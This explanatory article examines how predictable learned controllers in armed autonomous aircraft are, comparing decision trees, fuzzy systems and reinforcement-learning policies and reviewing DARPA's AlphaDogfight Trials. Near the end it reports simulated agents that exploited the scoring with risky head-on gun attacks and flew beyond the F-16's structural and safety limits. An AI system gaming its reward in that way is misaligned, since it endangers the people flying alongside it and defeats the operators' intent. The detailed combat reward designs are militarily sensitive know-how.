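# Autonomous weapons and the predictability of learned combat behaviour

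## What does it mean for an armed autonomous aircraft to be predictable?

An armed autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and whose software can perform at least part of its mission without continuous human control. Several air forces are developing one kind, the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that fights alongside crewed fighters under human direction. A CCA is also an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A CCA that flies itself but cannot fire until a pilot gives permission falls outside that definition. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that the official definitions used by states and international bodies stress different features of these weapons, which leads them to treat the ethical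 and legal problems differently.

Predictability is how well a given person can say in advance what a system will do, or what effects it will have, in given circumstances. For most of the history of automated weapons, engineers specified the behaviour themselves. A rules-based controller is software that chooses actions by following conditions and responses that people wrote down. A learned controller instead chooses actions based on its training, the results of which are usually stored in a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers. Policy has been slow to reflect this change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that existing treaties, principles and deployment norms do not distinguish between conventional autonomous weapons and those built on modern AI.

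### One engagement, step by step

When a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) patrolling ahead of a crewed fighter picks up a radar echo, the system first has to find the object by separating it from noise and tracking it as it moves. The next step is to identify it, for example as an enemy fighter, an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If three enemy aircraft are in range, a person or the system has to select which one to attack, and when. Engagement covers the remaining steps, from manoeuvring into a firing position to releasing the missile.

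Software can take over any of these steps separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, calls selecting and attacking targets a weapon's "critical functions". The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that a weapon can have autonomy in only these functions. Armed drones commonly have the reverse arrangement, in which software may handle flight and navigation while a remote operator controls the targeting. A 2017 count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which the ICRC cites, found 154 weapons with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Of these, 49 could select and attack targets without human intervention. In another 50, the software only recognised targets and a person made the decision. The 49 generally ran on simple written rules. For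 example, a typical air defence system fires if an incoming object's speed and path fall within set limits.

Militaries automate more steps largely for speed, and because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remote operator. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, discuss both motives and borrow a scheme that sorts a weapon's tasks into mobility, health (fuel and damage), interoperability (communication with others), intelligence and force. They think debate tends to focus too narrowly on force, because software that positions a weapon can determine how well its targeting software performs, and the same perception software may serve both. It therefore matters which step the learned part controls, but limiting it to flying doesn't stop it from affecting the use of force. On the patrol above, a learned controller that only flies the jet still sets the angle from which the sensors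 view the unknown aircraft, and how many seconds the human has before the chance to fire is gone.

### Predictability, reliability, determinism, understandability

A weapon can have any one of these four properties and lack another, but people often treat them as the same. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, notes that in international debates the single word "transparency" covers predictability, reliability, understandability and more.

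Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function without failure. The ethicist Wendell Wallach told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that engineers had long managed with reliability alone. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he wrote that a separate idea of predictability was needed only because that standard "no longer suffice[s]" for increasingly autonomous machines. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine that explodes whenever more than a certain weight presses on it. Such a mine is highly reliable, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. The mine is therefore predictable only in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, knowing the process by which a weapon works, and not in the broad sense, knowing the outcome of using it.

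The ICRC's airborne example is the anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone that waits over an area until it detects a particular radar signal and then dives on the source. Even if it works every time, its user does not know which radar it will hit, where or when it will strike, or whether civilians will be nearby. Conversely, a missile that fails to explode one time in five is unreliable, but a commander who knows the failure rate can plan around it.

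A deterministic machine always gives the same output for the same input, but its behaviour can still be impossible to foresee. Suppose engineers train a neural network in a simulator to fly air combat, then freeze it so that its parameters no longer change. Many times a second, the network takes in speed, height and the opponent's position, and returns commands for the controls. If the software always uses the network's top-ranked action, identical inputs give identical commands, apart from small hardware effects. An engineer can therefore replay a recorded fight and reproduce every turn exactly. But nobody can say before the fight what those turns will be, because the inputs depend on what the opponent will do. Even when the inputs are specified in advance, the network contains no readable rule from which an engineer could work out the commands, so the practical way to find them is to run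 it.

Like the designers of a learned controller, the designers of a rules-based controller do not know what the opponent will do. The ICRC accepts that even deterministic, rule-based systems are not broadly predictable when the design is complex and the environment varies. But someone with access to the code of a rules-based controller can trace what the aircraft would do if, for example, an opponent appeared behind it at low level. In the ICRC's terms, every autonomous weapon lacks some broad predictability because events in its surroundings trigger it, and machine learning removes narrow predictability as well.

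Random behaviour can still be predictable in some respects. If a controller breaks left or right with equal odds whenever a missile approaches, no one can predict its next turn, but it is still possible to predict that about half of a hundred turns will go each way and that the aircraft will never climb instead. Designers may have good reason to add randomness. Kwik and Van Engers mention it as a defence against enemies who try to exploit a system by manipulating what it senses, though it also makes the system somewhat less predictable.

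Understandability is about knowing why a system acts as it does. A catalogue of publications from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2023) sums up the common demand: AI should do what people expect, "and it must do so for intelligible reasons". A landmine is about as easy to understand as a weapon can be, but people who understand it still can't predict who its victim will be. Conversely, a test pilot who has flown against a learned controller for two hundred hours might become good at guessing its next move without knowing why it makes it. But those guesses depend on new situations resembling the ones the pilot has seen. In an unfamiliar situation, the pilot has no basis for a prediction, while someone who knew why the controller acts as it does might still be able to work out what it would do.

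### Predictable to whom, about what, and where

The fullest treatment of predictability for a policy audience is *The Black Box, Unlocked*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for UNIDIR in 2020. UNIDIR announced the study in *Mystery Machines* (2020), where it complained of "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) restates the study's finding that predictability and understandability "are not static or universally measurable qualities". How far someone can anticipate a system depends, among other things, on how well that person can understand it and on the environment in which it operates.

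The same aircraft can be fairly predictable to the person who tested it and opaque to the commander who sends it out. The engineer who trained the controller knows what the training rewarded and can run the network on any situation. The tester has statistics from thousands of simulated fights and perhaps a few dozen flights. The commander, whose foresight matters most when the aircraft is sent out, has a briefing, a map and a deadline. A civilian living under the flight path knows none of this and has the simpler need of knowing which places are dangerous. Knowing how this type of software works in general is also not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* points out that to foresee what a learning machine will do, a person must know what that machine has learned. If it goes on learning after delivery, even its designers lose that knowledge. According to the ICRC,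 developers of most civilian systems avoid this by stopping the training before release.

Predictability also depends on what is being predicted, which could be the aircraft's next turn, the outcome of its mission, or the effects on the ground. One of these may be predictable when another is not. The ICRC compares a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward) to a drop of water that lands on an unknown mountain. An onlooker knows that gravity will bring the drop to the lake below, but not by what route or when. Similarly, a tester might be confident that a learned controller will beat a certain opponent nine times in ten, but be unable to say how any one fight will begin. The anti-radar weapon has a predictable route but an unpredictable result, because it will dive at the signal and nobody knows what stands beside the transmitter. A good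 record on one level is therefore poor evidence about another. For example, a high rate of simulated victories reveals almost nothing about where the wreckage and the missed shots will land.

The remaining variable is the environment. Kwik and Van Engers draw on a standard classification from AI textbooks, which sorts environments by how much of the relevant situation a machine can observe, whether an action always has the same result, whether other agents are present and whether they compete, and whether things change while the machine is still computing. The sky is simple by some of these measures because it holds few objects, and the ICRC gives this relative simplicity as one reason why an autopilot is far easier to assure than a self-driving car. Combat removes much of that advantage by adding an opponent who hides, jams, bluffs and looks for whatever confuses the software. The ICRC expects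 the user of a weapon to assume that an adversary will constantly try to deceive the weapon. Predictable behaviour on a calm test range therefore does not establish that an aircraft will be predictable in combat.

Holland Michel took this further in a second UNIDIR study, *Known Unknowns* (2021). He concluded that autonomous systems will fail in ways that no one can specifically anticipate, because war zones supply data that are incomplete, false or different from the data used in development (a mismatch engineers call distribution shift). When UNIDIR released the study, he called these failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That may be too strong if it is meant to set autonomous systems apart, since crewed aircraft also fail in ways that surprise their makers. Even so, a commander using an autonomous system is in the awkward position of knowing that something will go wrong at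 some point but not what.

This relativity is in some tension with what the 2020 study recommends. A summary of the study, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, lists among its proposals a common vocabulary and standardised metrics for grading predictability. If predictability varies with the observer and the setting, an aircraft can't be given a single grade. A workable metric would have to specify who is predicting, what they are predicting and under what conditions. For instance, it could measure how often trained commanders correctly forecast whether a jet will leave its assigned area when an enemy is jamming its radar.

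### The "predictability problem"

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines a system as predictable to the extent that someone can say beforehand what it will do. The definition covers correct and incorrect outcomes alike, which matters in air combat because a manoeuvre that no one expected may well be the one that wins. That manoeuvre still counts as unpredictable, and it can endanger a wingman flying in the space the jet suddenly turns into, even if it wins the fight.

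Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, define the predictability problem as the limited certainty with which anyone can predict how an autonomous weapon, or an AI system more broadly, will behave after deployment. In their view, the problem predates machine learning. Mathematicians have proved limits on predicting artificial systems since the 1950s. Rice's theorem, for example, shows that for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, no general procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. Engineers can still establish a good deal about one particular program. Blanchard and colleagues also treat predictability as a spectrum, from mechanical systems that hardly adapt to systems so erratic that no military would want them. Real weapons lie somewhere between, which complicates the ICRC's proposal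 to prohibit "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, because someone has to decide where the prohibition starts.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that a machine's hardware and software specifications, which they call its affordances, limit what it can do and so how unpredictable it can be. However it was trained, a jet cannot fire a missile it does not carry, reach a city beyond its fuel range, or turn more tightly than its airframe and engine allow. If no software path connects the learned controller to the weapon release, the controller cannot release a weapon. A commander who cannot foresee what the aircraft will do can still work out the worst it could do. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want regulators to weigh predictability together with likely harm, and they allow that a highly unpredictable component with negligible impact might be acceptable.

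The reassurance that physical limits provide depends on the aircraft. A small drone with a ten-minute battery and a light warhead can do so little that these limits make its behaviour mostly predictable. A jet with several missiles and a range of many hundreds of kilometres can do far more, and its physical limits allow it to shoot down an airliner as well as the intended enemy.

### Why armies want foresight too

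Armed forces need predictability as much as campaigners against autonomous weapons do. The ICRC calls predictability and reliability essential for military command and control as well as for lawful use. A commander planning a strike has to know roughly where each aircraft will be, what it will have fired and how much fuel it will have left, because tankers, jammers and other crews are all working to the same timetable. A CCA whose movements its own side cannot anticipate could collide with the fighter beside it and, if armed, might fire on friendly forces. The ICRC notes that air defence systems with autonomous modes have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could deactivate them. Those systems generally follow written rules rather than learned behaviour.

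Automated Decision Research's *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) collects governments' statements to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper included there, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden wrote that humans should always have "sufficient assurance" that weapons, once activated, will act foreseeably. Austria tied predictability to the ability to estimate the effects of using a weapon. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to make such an estimate, because they must judge the expected harm to civilians before an attack.

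There is less agreement about what to give up for predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on AI in general, argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. An air force would find that hard to accept without qualification, since a predictable aircraft is no protection if it loses the fight. Kwik and Van Engers describe militaries making the opposite trade, giving up some predictability by moving to opaque models because these perform better in complicated tasks and surroundings.

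Blame also depends on foresight. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that no one could have specifically anticipated. They add that the certainty that something will fail might itself count as grounds for anticipating harm, in which case the officer who launched the aircraft had enough warning.

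## How do rules-based and learned controllers choose an action?

Suppose an uncrewed jet is flying level at 3,000 metres and 700 kilometres per hour when its sensors pick up an enemy fighter two kilometres behind it and closing. Whether the jet's controller is rules-based or learned, it has to respond within a fraction of a second by moving the control surfaces and throttle.

### Decision trees and state machines

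A decision tree is a set of conditions that software checks in a fixed order until one of them leads to an action. A toy version for air combat could have five rules, which the aircraft runs through many times a second:

1. If a missile is approaching, turn hard across its path and release decoys.
2. If altitude is below 300 metres, climb.
3. If an enemy is behind and within 3 kilometres, and own speed is above 600 km/h, turn hard towards the enemy.
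4. If an enemy is behind and within 3 kilometres, and own speed is 600 km/h or less, dive to gain speed.
5. Otherwise, continue the patrol.

The first rule does not apply to the jet described above because there is no missile, and the second does not apply because the jet is at 3,000 metres. The third rule applies, so the jet turns hard towards its pursuer. Anyone with the list can work out what the jet would have done in other circumstances. At 550 km/h it would have dived, and at 250 metres it would have climbed whatever the enemy was doing, because the altitude rule comes earlier in the list.

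In a rules-based controller, the order of the rules matters as much as their content. *BVR Gym* (2024) presents a simulator for long-range air combat in which the opposing aircraft is controlled by a behaviour tree, a related structure whose branches the software tries from left to right. The missile evasion branch is to the left of the attack branch, so evading a missile takes priority over attacking.

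A state machine adds a simple memory. The simulated fighter in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) is always in one of four states: Combat Air Patrol, Commit, Abort or Break. Two calculated indices, one for its offensive position and one for its vulnerability, guide its switches between states. If an enemy got behind the fighter while it was in Commit, the vulnerability index would rise and the fighter would switch to a defensive state, either Abort or Break. Predicting its next move requires knowing both its current state and its surroundings, since the same enemy at the same distance can produce different responses in Combat Air Patrol and Commit.

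Most strategy games and combat simulations use hand-written methods like these because they are reliable, predictable and easy to build, according to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a dissertation on software for wargames. The dissertation adds that a rule-based system performs only as well as its rules allow. In the toy tree, an enemy 3.1 kilometres behind triggers no response, so the jet continues its patrol. Writing better rules takes a lot of work. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024), developers usually interview expert pilots, turn the answers into a conceptual model and then program the model as a script, and knowledge can get lost at each step.

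### The same situation in a neural network

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained for simulated F-16 and A-4 jets in close-range cannon fights. The controllers fly the aircraft, choose the tactics and fire the cannon. They do not recognise targets, because the simulator supplies the enemy's position.

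At every time step the controller receives an observation vector, which is a list of numbers in a fixed order. The numbers describe the aircraft's own position, speed, acceleration and heading, the distance to the nearest enemy, and the angles between the two aircraft. The software scales each number to lie between −1 and 1. The presence of an enemy behind the aircraft is represented only by the values of the angles, not by a separate entry.

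The list then passes through the network. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a function that keeps the sum within bounds. The outputs of one layer become the inputs to the next. In this design the layers are 200 neurons wide, and the final one produces settings for the aileron (roll), elevator (pitch), rudder (yaw) and throttle, plus a command to shoot or hold fire. For the jet with an enemy behind it, the result might be strong aileron and elevator, full throttle and no shot, which amounts to a hard banked turn. This could be the same action the decision tree chose, but in the network any connection between "enemy behind" and "turn" is spread over thousands of weights rather than written in a line of code.

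The policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The software can then choose an action at random according to those probabilities or always choose the most likely one.

### The objective and the reward

The designers of a learned controller do not write the responses. They write a score, and a training algorithm searches for weights that make the score high. In reinforcement learning the quantity to maximise is usually

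E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here t counts the time steps from now on, and r_t is the reward at step t, a number that the designers' formula assigns to what has just happened. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Σ adds up the rewards over all the steps. E is the expected value, the average over everything that could vary, such as the opponent's moves and the controller's own random choices.

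Selmonaj and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.995, and their simulator advances 0.01 seconds per step. If the controller acts at every step, a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one (0.995 to the power 200), and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. A human pilot might accept a poor position now for a much better one in half a minute, but this objective gives the controller almost no direct incentive to do so.

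Their design has two levels. A high-level policy, the commander, picks one of three low-level policies called "engage", "attack" and "defend", and the chosen one works the controls for up to fifteen steps before the commander chooses again. Each low-level policy is a separate network with its own reward. The "engage" policy should bring the jet in behind the enemy with its nose pointing at the target, so its reward includes a posture score between 0 and 1:

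posture = √(b_a · b_t · b_r · b_d)

Three of the four factors are bell-shaped (Gaussian or nearly Gaussian) functions of angles:

- b_a = exp(−(ω_a / 10°)²), where ω_a is the aspect angle
- b_t = exp(−(ω_t / 10°)⁴), where ω_t is the antenna train angle
- b_r = exp(−(ω_r / 25°)²), where ω_r is the jet's own roll angle

The aspect and antenna train angles describe where the two aircraft are and which way they point. Both are zero when the jet is directly behind the enemy and aimed straight at it. The last factor, b_d, equals 1 within the cannon's range of 3.5 kilometres and shrinks beyond it.

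A jet 3 kilometres from its target, rolled by 10° and with aspect and antenna train angles both at 5°, has factors of 0.78, 0.94, 0.85 and 1. The posture score is the square root of their product, 0.62, which is 0.79. If both angles widen to 15° and nothing else changes, the first two factors drop to 0.105 and 0.006, and the score falls to 0.024, about a thirty-third of what it was. A human observer might barely notice the ten-degree difference, but under this scoring the first position is very good and the second is nearly worthless.

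For the jet with an enemy on its tail, both angles are close to 180° and the posture score is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. It is still zero at 90°. Because the score does not rise during the first half of an escape, the "engage" policy has to learn by trial and error that turning away from danger eventually leads to a reward. The "defend" policy has a more useful signal here, since its reward rises whenever the distance to the enemy grows.

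The full "engage" reward at each step is 0.05 times the posture score, minus 0.1 for each shot fired and minus 5 if the jet crashes, leaves the map or gets shot down. Before discounting, a hundred steps (one simulated second) of perfect posture offset the penalty for being shot down. No rule states how much danger the aircraft should accept for a good firing position. That balance follows from these numbers, and few people could see it without doing the calculation.

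### How training changes the weights

Training begins with weights that produce roughly random flying. Selmonaj and colleagues use a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate how much discounted reward will follow from a given situation. Suppose the critic's estimate is −2 when an enemy is behind the jet. In one practice fight, the jet happens to fly straight and is shot down, for a total of about −5. The outcome is 3 worse than expected, so the action has an "advantage" of −3. In another fight, the jet turns hard and survives, for a total of −0.5 and an advantage of +1.5.

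The algorithm then calculates, for every weight in the network, how a tiny change in it would affect the probability of each of these actions. It shifts all the weights slightly so that the turn becomes more likely in such situations and flying straight on less likely. For an action with advantage A, the training step tries to increase

A·q − |A|·(q − 1)² / (2ε)

where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and ε is a constant that the designers set to 0.25. The first term rewards making good actions more likely. The second penalises large changes, because an abrupt update based on a few lucky fights could ruin a policy that was working. For a good action the expression peaks at q = 1.25, and for a bad one at q = 0.75. Each round of training thus aims to make an action at most about a quarter more or less likely, after which the jets fly new practice fights and the process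 repeats over millions of recorded steps.

The designers choose the controller's training opponents as well as its reward. In this case, the first opponent flew towards random locations, and the second pursued the controller and fired at it. The controller then fought copies of itself, and finally a mixture of earlier trained policies. A situation that never came up in these fights had no direct influence on the network's weights, but the network will still output some command if that situation occurs.

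Even an engineer who knew the whole reward formula and every training scenario, including the opponents, could not work out from them how the aircraft would fight, because the update method used in training also affects its behaviour. When the team trained its commander with an older method, PPO, and kept the parameters the same, the win rate in three-against-three fights hardly changed, but the commander chose "attack" 56 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent with the newer method.

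A learned controller's freedom depends on what its reward measures. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated F-16 with a similar two-level design, in which learned software flies the aircraft and chooses tactics. The aircraft has no trigger, because the simulator counts damage whenever its nose points closely enough at an opponent within range. Two of the low-level policies had a reward that ignored the angle from the opponent's tail, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

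At the other extreme, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to fly loops and other set manoeuvres in a simulator. The learned software only flies the aircraft. The reward compares the roll, yaw, flight-path angle and speed at each moment with a target taken from a test pilot's flight or a constructed trajectory, and penalises jerky commands. Someone who knows what a loop looks like can predict the path quite well, even though nobody wrote down the stick movements. A learned controller that follows a prescribed path is much easier to predict than one rewarded for beating an opponent.

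### What an engineer can inspect

With a rules-based controller, an engineer can see which condition applied and change a threshold. With a learned one, the engineer can read the reward formula and the description of the training, and can print out every weight, but the weights are of little direct use. Each of the low-level networks of Pope and colleagues has a single hidden layer of 12,288 neurons, so even if the observation vector held only thirty numbers, the first set of connections alone would contain more than 360,000 weights. The engineer can also run the network on an imagined situation, but this shows only what it would do in that one case.

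Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a tester could go through all of them in an afternoon. Twenty measurements, such as speed, height and various angles, can combine in 10^20 ways even if each is divided coarsely into ten levels. A computer that checked a million of these combinations every second would need about three million years to check them all.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of written rules, since a rules-based controller that reads the same twenty measurements faces the same 10^20 combinations. But its thresholds sort them into a few groups. The toy tree has only five outcomes, and the jet gets the same order at 2,000 metres as at 2,001 unless some rule mentions that height. An engineer can't read off such groups from a network, so a good response to one combination doesn't guarantee a good response to a similar one. For both controllers,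 the count covers only single moments, and a fight consists of thousands of moments in sequence.

The two-level design makes some of the process visible. An engineer can log that the commander switched from "engage" to "defend" when the enemy came within a certain distance, and can tabulate over many fights when it tends to do so. Selmonaj and colleagues say this structure supports explainable reasoning. But "defend" is only the designers' name for a network that was rewarded for keeping away from the enemy, and an engineer cannot tell from the log why the commander chose it or which way the aircraft will turn.

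A replayed fight can also end differently on different hardware. Pope and colleagues found that identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The controller acts fifty times per simulated second, so these differences built up, and sometimes it won a fight on one machine and lost the same fight on another. The team suspected that hardware rounding caused the differences, and trained the networks using numbers with fewer digits to make their behaviour consistent.

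### Mixtures of rules and learning

Many designs combine the two approaches, and their predictability depends on which part does what. If written rules choose among learned skills, a person can tell from the rules when the aircraft will defend itself, but not how it will move while doing so. The toy tree would work this way if its third rule activated a learned "defend" network instead of a fixed turn.

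In dynamic scripting, which Gorton and colleagues describe, people write the responses and learning determines which ones the aircraft uses. The software holds a library of if-then rules, each with a weight, and draws some of them at random to make a script for the next fight. If the weights total 100, a rule with a weight of 30 has a 30 per cent chance of selection in a draw. If the aircraft does well with that rule, its weight rises and other rules' weights fall to keep the total constant. An observer who knows the library knows every response the aircraft could make, but not which ones will be in the next script.

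A single policy can also learn to handle weapons and flying together. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for a simulated F-16 that learns to make a discrete choice first, such as whether to release a weapon or use a defensive system, and then to select a manoeuvre based on that choice. The designers deliberately kept several manoeuvres available after the same weapon release, so an observer who sees the aircraft fire can only partly predict what it will do next.

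Fuzzy logic makes the distinction between rules and learning even less clear. In a fuzzy rule, a condition such as "close" can be true to a degree, rather than only true or false. Gorton and colleagues give the example "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink", where a jink is a sudden evasive turn. If the enemy is "in pursuit" to degree 0.6 and "close" to degree 0.8, the combined condition is true to the lower degree, 0.6, so the aircraft jinks if the threshold is 0.5.

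*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes ALPHA, the best-known air-combat controller of this type. In simulation, ALPHA controls the movement and weapons of a group of aircraft and chooses their tactics, using more than 150 inputs. It decides using if-then rules with terms such as "far away" and "very threatening". A learning system tuned the rules and the meanings of these terms by testing many variants in simulated missions and building new variants from the results. The designers again specified a score, which fell continuously while ALPHA's aircraft were in danger, and added lessons from expert pilots.

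One branch of ALPHA would calculate a "defensiveness" value between 0 and 100 per cent in two stages when an enemy is closing from behind. The first stage combines the distance between the two aircraft and their altitudes into an effective range, and the second combines that range with the threat's direction and rate of turn. Splitting the problem keeps the rule set small. If every quantity had three levels, one table for all five inputs would need 3^5 = 243 rules, while two stages with three inputs each would need 27 + 27 = 54. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge that the designers may miss ways in which the separate decisions affect each other. Because the second stage receives altitude and distance only as a single combined number, it can't respond to a dangerous combination of altitude and turn rate.

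The advantage over a neural network is that the learning still produces a set of rules. Ernest and Cohen explain that engineers can translate these rules into formal logic and have a program check whether a stated property holds for all starting conditions at once. The paper, co-written by employees of ALPHA's developer, presents this as something the method makes possible. Even readable rules can be hard to follow when a learning system has tuned hundreds of them to work together.

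### Frozen and continuing learning

If developers freeze the policy before deployment and load the same copy into every aircraft, the network that flies is the one they tested, though they may not have tested it in the situations it will meet. If the weights keep changing in use, the network on its twentieth mission is no longer the one they tested, and two jets that started with the same network may respond differently to the same pursuer.

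Learning in use also has practical difficulties. The aircraft would need a trustworthy reward signal from real fights, of which there may be few, and it could not replay a fight it lost. Reinforcement learning also depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. Selmonaj and colleagues encouraged exploration early in training and then reduced the encouragement to zero. An armed jet that experiments beside a crewed fighter puts people at risk, whereas a simulator can be restarted after a bad experiment.

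A frozen policy can still respond differently to situations that look the same if its inputs include earlier moments. Gorton and colleagues cite air-combat networks that take in a few previous time steps, including one that uses the last five along with the present one. Without any change to its weights, such a network may turn left when an enemy reaches a certain spot from the right and climb when the same enemy reaches that spot from above.

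ALPHA falls between the two because it adapts without full retraining. During a mission, it changes the range at which it fires if the enemy keeps evading its missiles, and it adjusts how defensively it acts if its first estimate of the enemy's weapons proves wrong. People chose in advance which quantities could change and in response to what, so the range of possible behaviour is easier to describe than it would be if every weight could change. In 2016 Ernest and Cohen were planning to extend this adaptation with a continuously updated model of each enemy weapon's range.

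### When written rules surprise their authors

People may still be unable to foresee what a large rules-based system will do. Even in the toy tree, two sensible rules can combine to produce a bad result. If the jet is at 350 metres and 580 km/h with the enemy still behind it, the fourth rule makes it dive to gain speed. When it drops below 300 metres, the second rule makes it climb, which slows it down. Back above 300 metres, it is still too slow, so it dives again. The jet keeps diving and climbing in front of the enemy's guns.

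*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that sufficiently complex rule-based systems can behave unexpectedly because of such interactions as well as ordinary bugs. For example, eight crewed F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would behave there. The report also cites an error rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing, and more than 20 million lines of code for the F-35 fighter. At that rate, between 2,000 and 10,000 errors would remain in the F-35's software.

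TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft and handles their tactics and weapons without supervision, has more than 7,500 written rules. These form about 28 million possible pairs, not counting larger groups. In *Self-Aware Synthetic Forces*, Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel report a perception that rule-based models like this are brittle, difficult to test and "opaque to inspection", a complaint now usually made about neural networks. To address this, they added rules that check whether the aircraft is making progress towards its goal and try something else if it is not.

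Long experience with a business program suggests the same. XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines, grew to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that it performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) attributed this partly to the fact that the purpose of individual rules was often not well specified, so a programmer could read what a rule did without knowing what it was for.

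CNAS concludes that both complex rules and neural networks can become opaque to trained users and even to designers, but it considers networks the harder case. One reason is that faults in a network are harder to correct. Engineers who find the bobbing jet can trace the fault to two rules and rewrite one of them, though they then have to check what else the change affects. A network has no faulty line to rewrite, so they can add the situation to the training and run it again, but this adjusts the same weights that produce all the aircraft's other responses.

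## What have learned air-combat agents done in simulation and in flight?

Most public knowledge of learned air-combat agents, as developers call this software, comes from one American programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began Air Combat Evolution (ACE) in 2019 to find out whether agents could earn pilots' trust in a dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. DARPA planned to develop the agents in simulation, then move them to small drones and then to a full-size F-16.

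### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before the main programme, DARPA held a competition in simulation, the AlphaDogfight Trials. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran it. Eight teams each built an agent to fly a simulated F-16 against a single opponent. Some agents used written rules and others relied entirely on machine learning. APL supplied practice opponents of increasing difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. "BUD FSM" was a state machine that recognised the stage of the fight and gave a scripted response. The hardest, "AlphaMav0", learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, without human input.

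According to Pope and colleagues, whose team from Lockheed Martin came second, the simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide ahead of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500

which gives 1 at 500 feet but only 0.2 at 2,500 feet. A fight ended after 300 seconds, or earlier if an aircraft took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet, which counted as a loss. The scoring included no penalty for a near miss.

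In the August 2020 final, Heron Systems' agent beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, call sign Banger, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. It won mostly with quick kills at the merge, the moment when two fighters meet and pass. Banger survived the first passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. In a less well-known result, Lockheed's agent also won five out of five against a graduate of the same course. Pope and colleagues report that it took aggressive shots head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes.

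Fighter pilots avoid head-on gun attacks in training because two jets flying at each other have very little time to avoid a collision. Banger flew much as F-16 pilots normally do. The agents had no reason to avoid such attacks, since they did the most damage at the shortest permitted range and lost nothing by nearly hitting the other aircraft. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success in the tournament largely to its aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks.

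The accuracy depended on information that no real fighter has. The simulator continuously gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, without sensor noise. Exact data matter most when the agent attacks a target approaching head-on and has to keep its nose within about a degree of it. APL designed the headset display to give the human pilot matching information, but the pilot had to read it off a screen while flying. DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the agents' wins over human experts.

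The agents also had not learned the rules that govern real practice fights. Defense News reports that their training did not yet cover safety guidelines, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet, or requirements such as combat training rules and weapons engagement zones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations left out the aircraft's structural limits, and that developers added them before live flights began. Banger therefore faced an opponent that could fly in ways that would be forbidden in a real F-16 and could possibly damage it.

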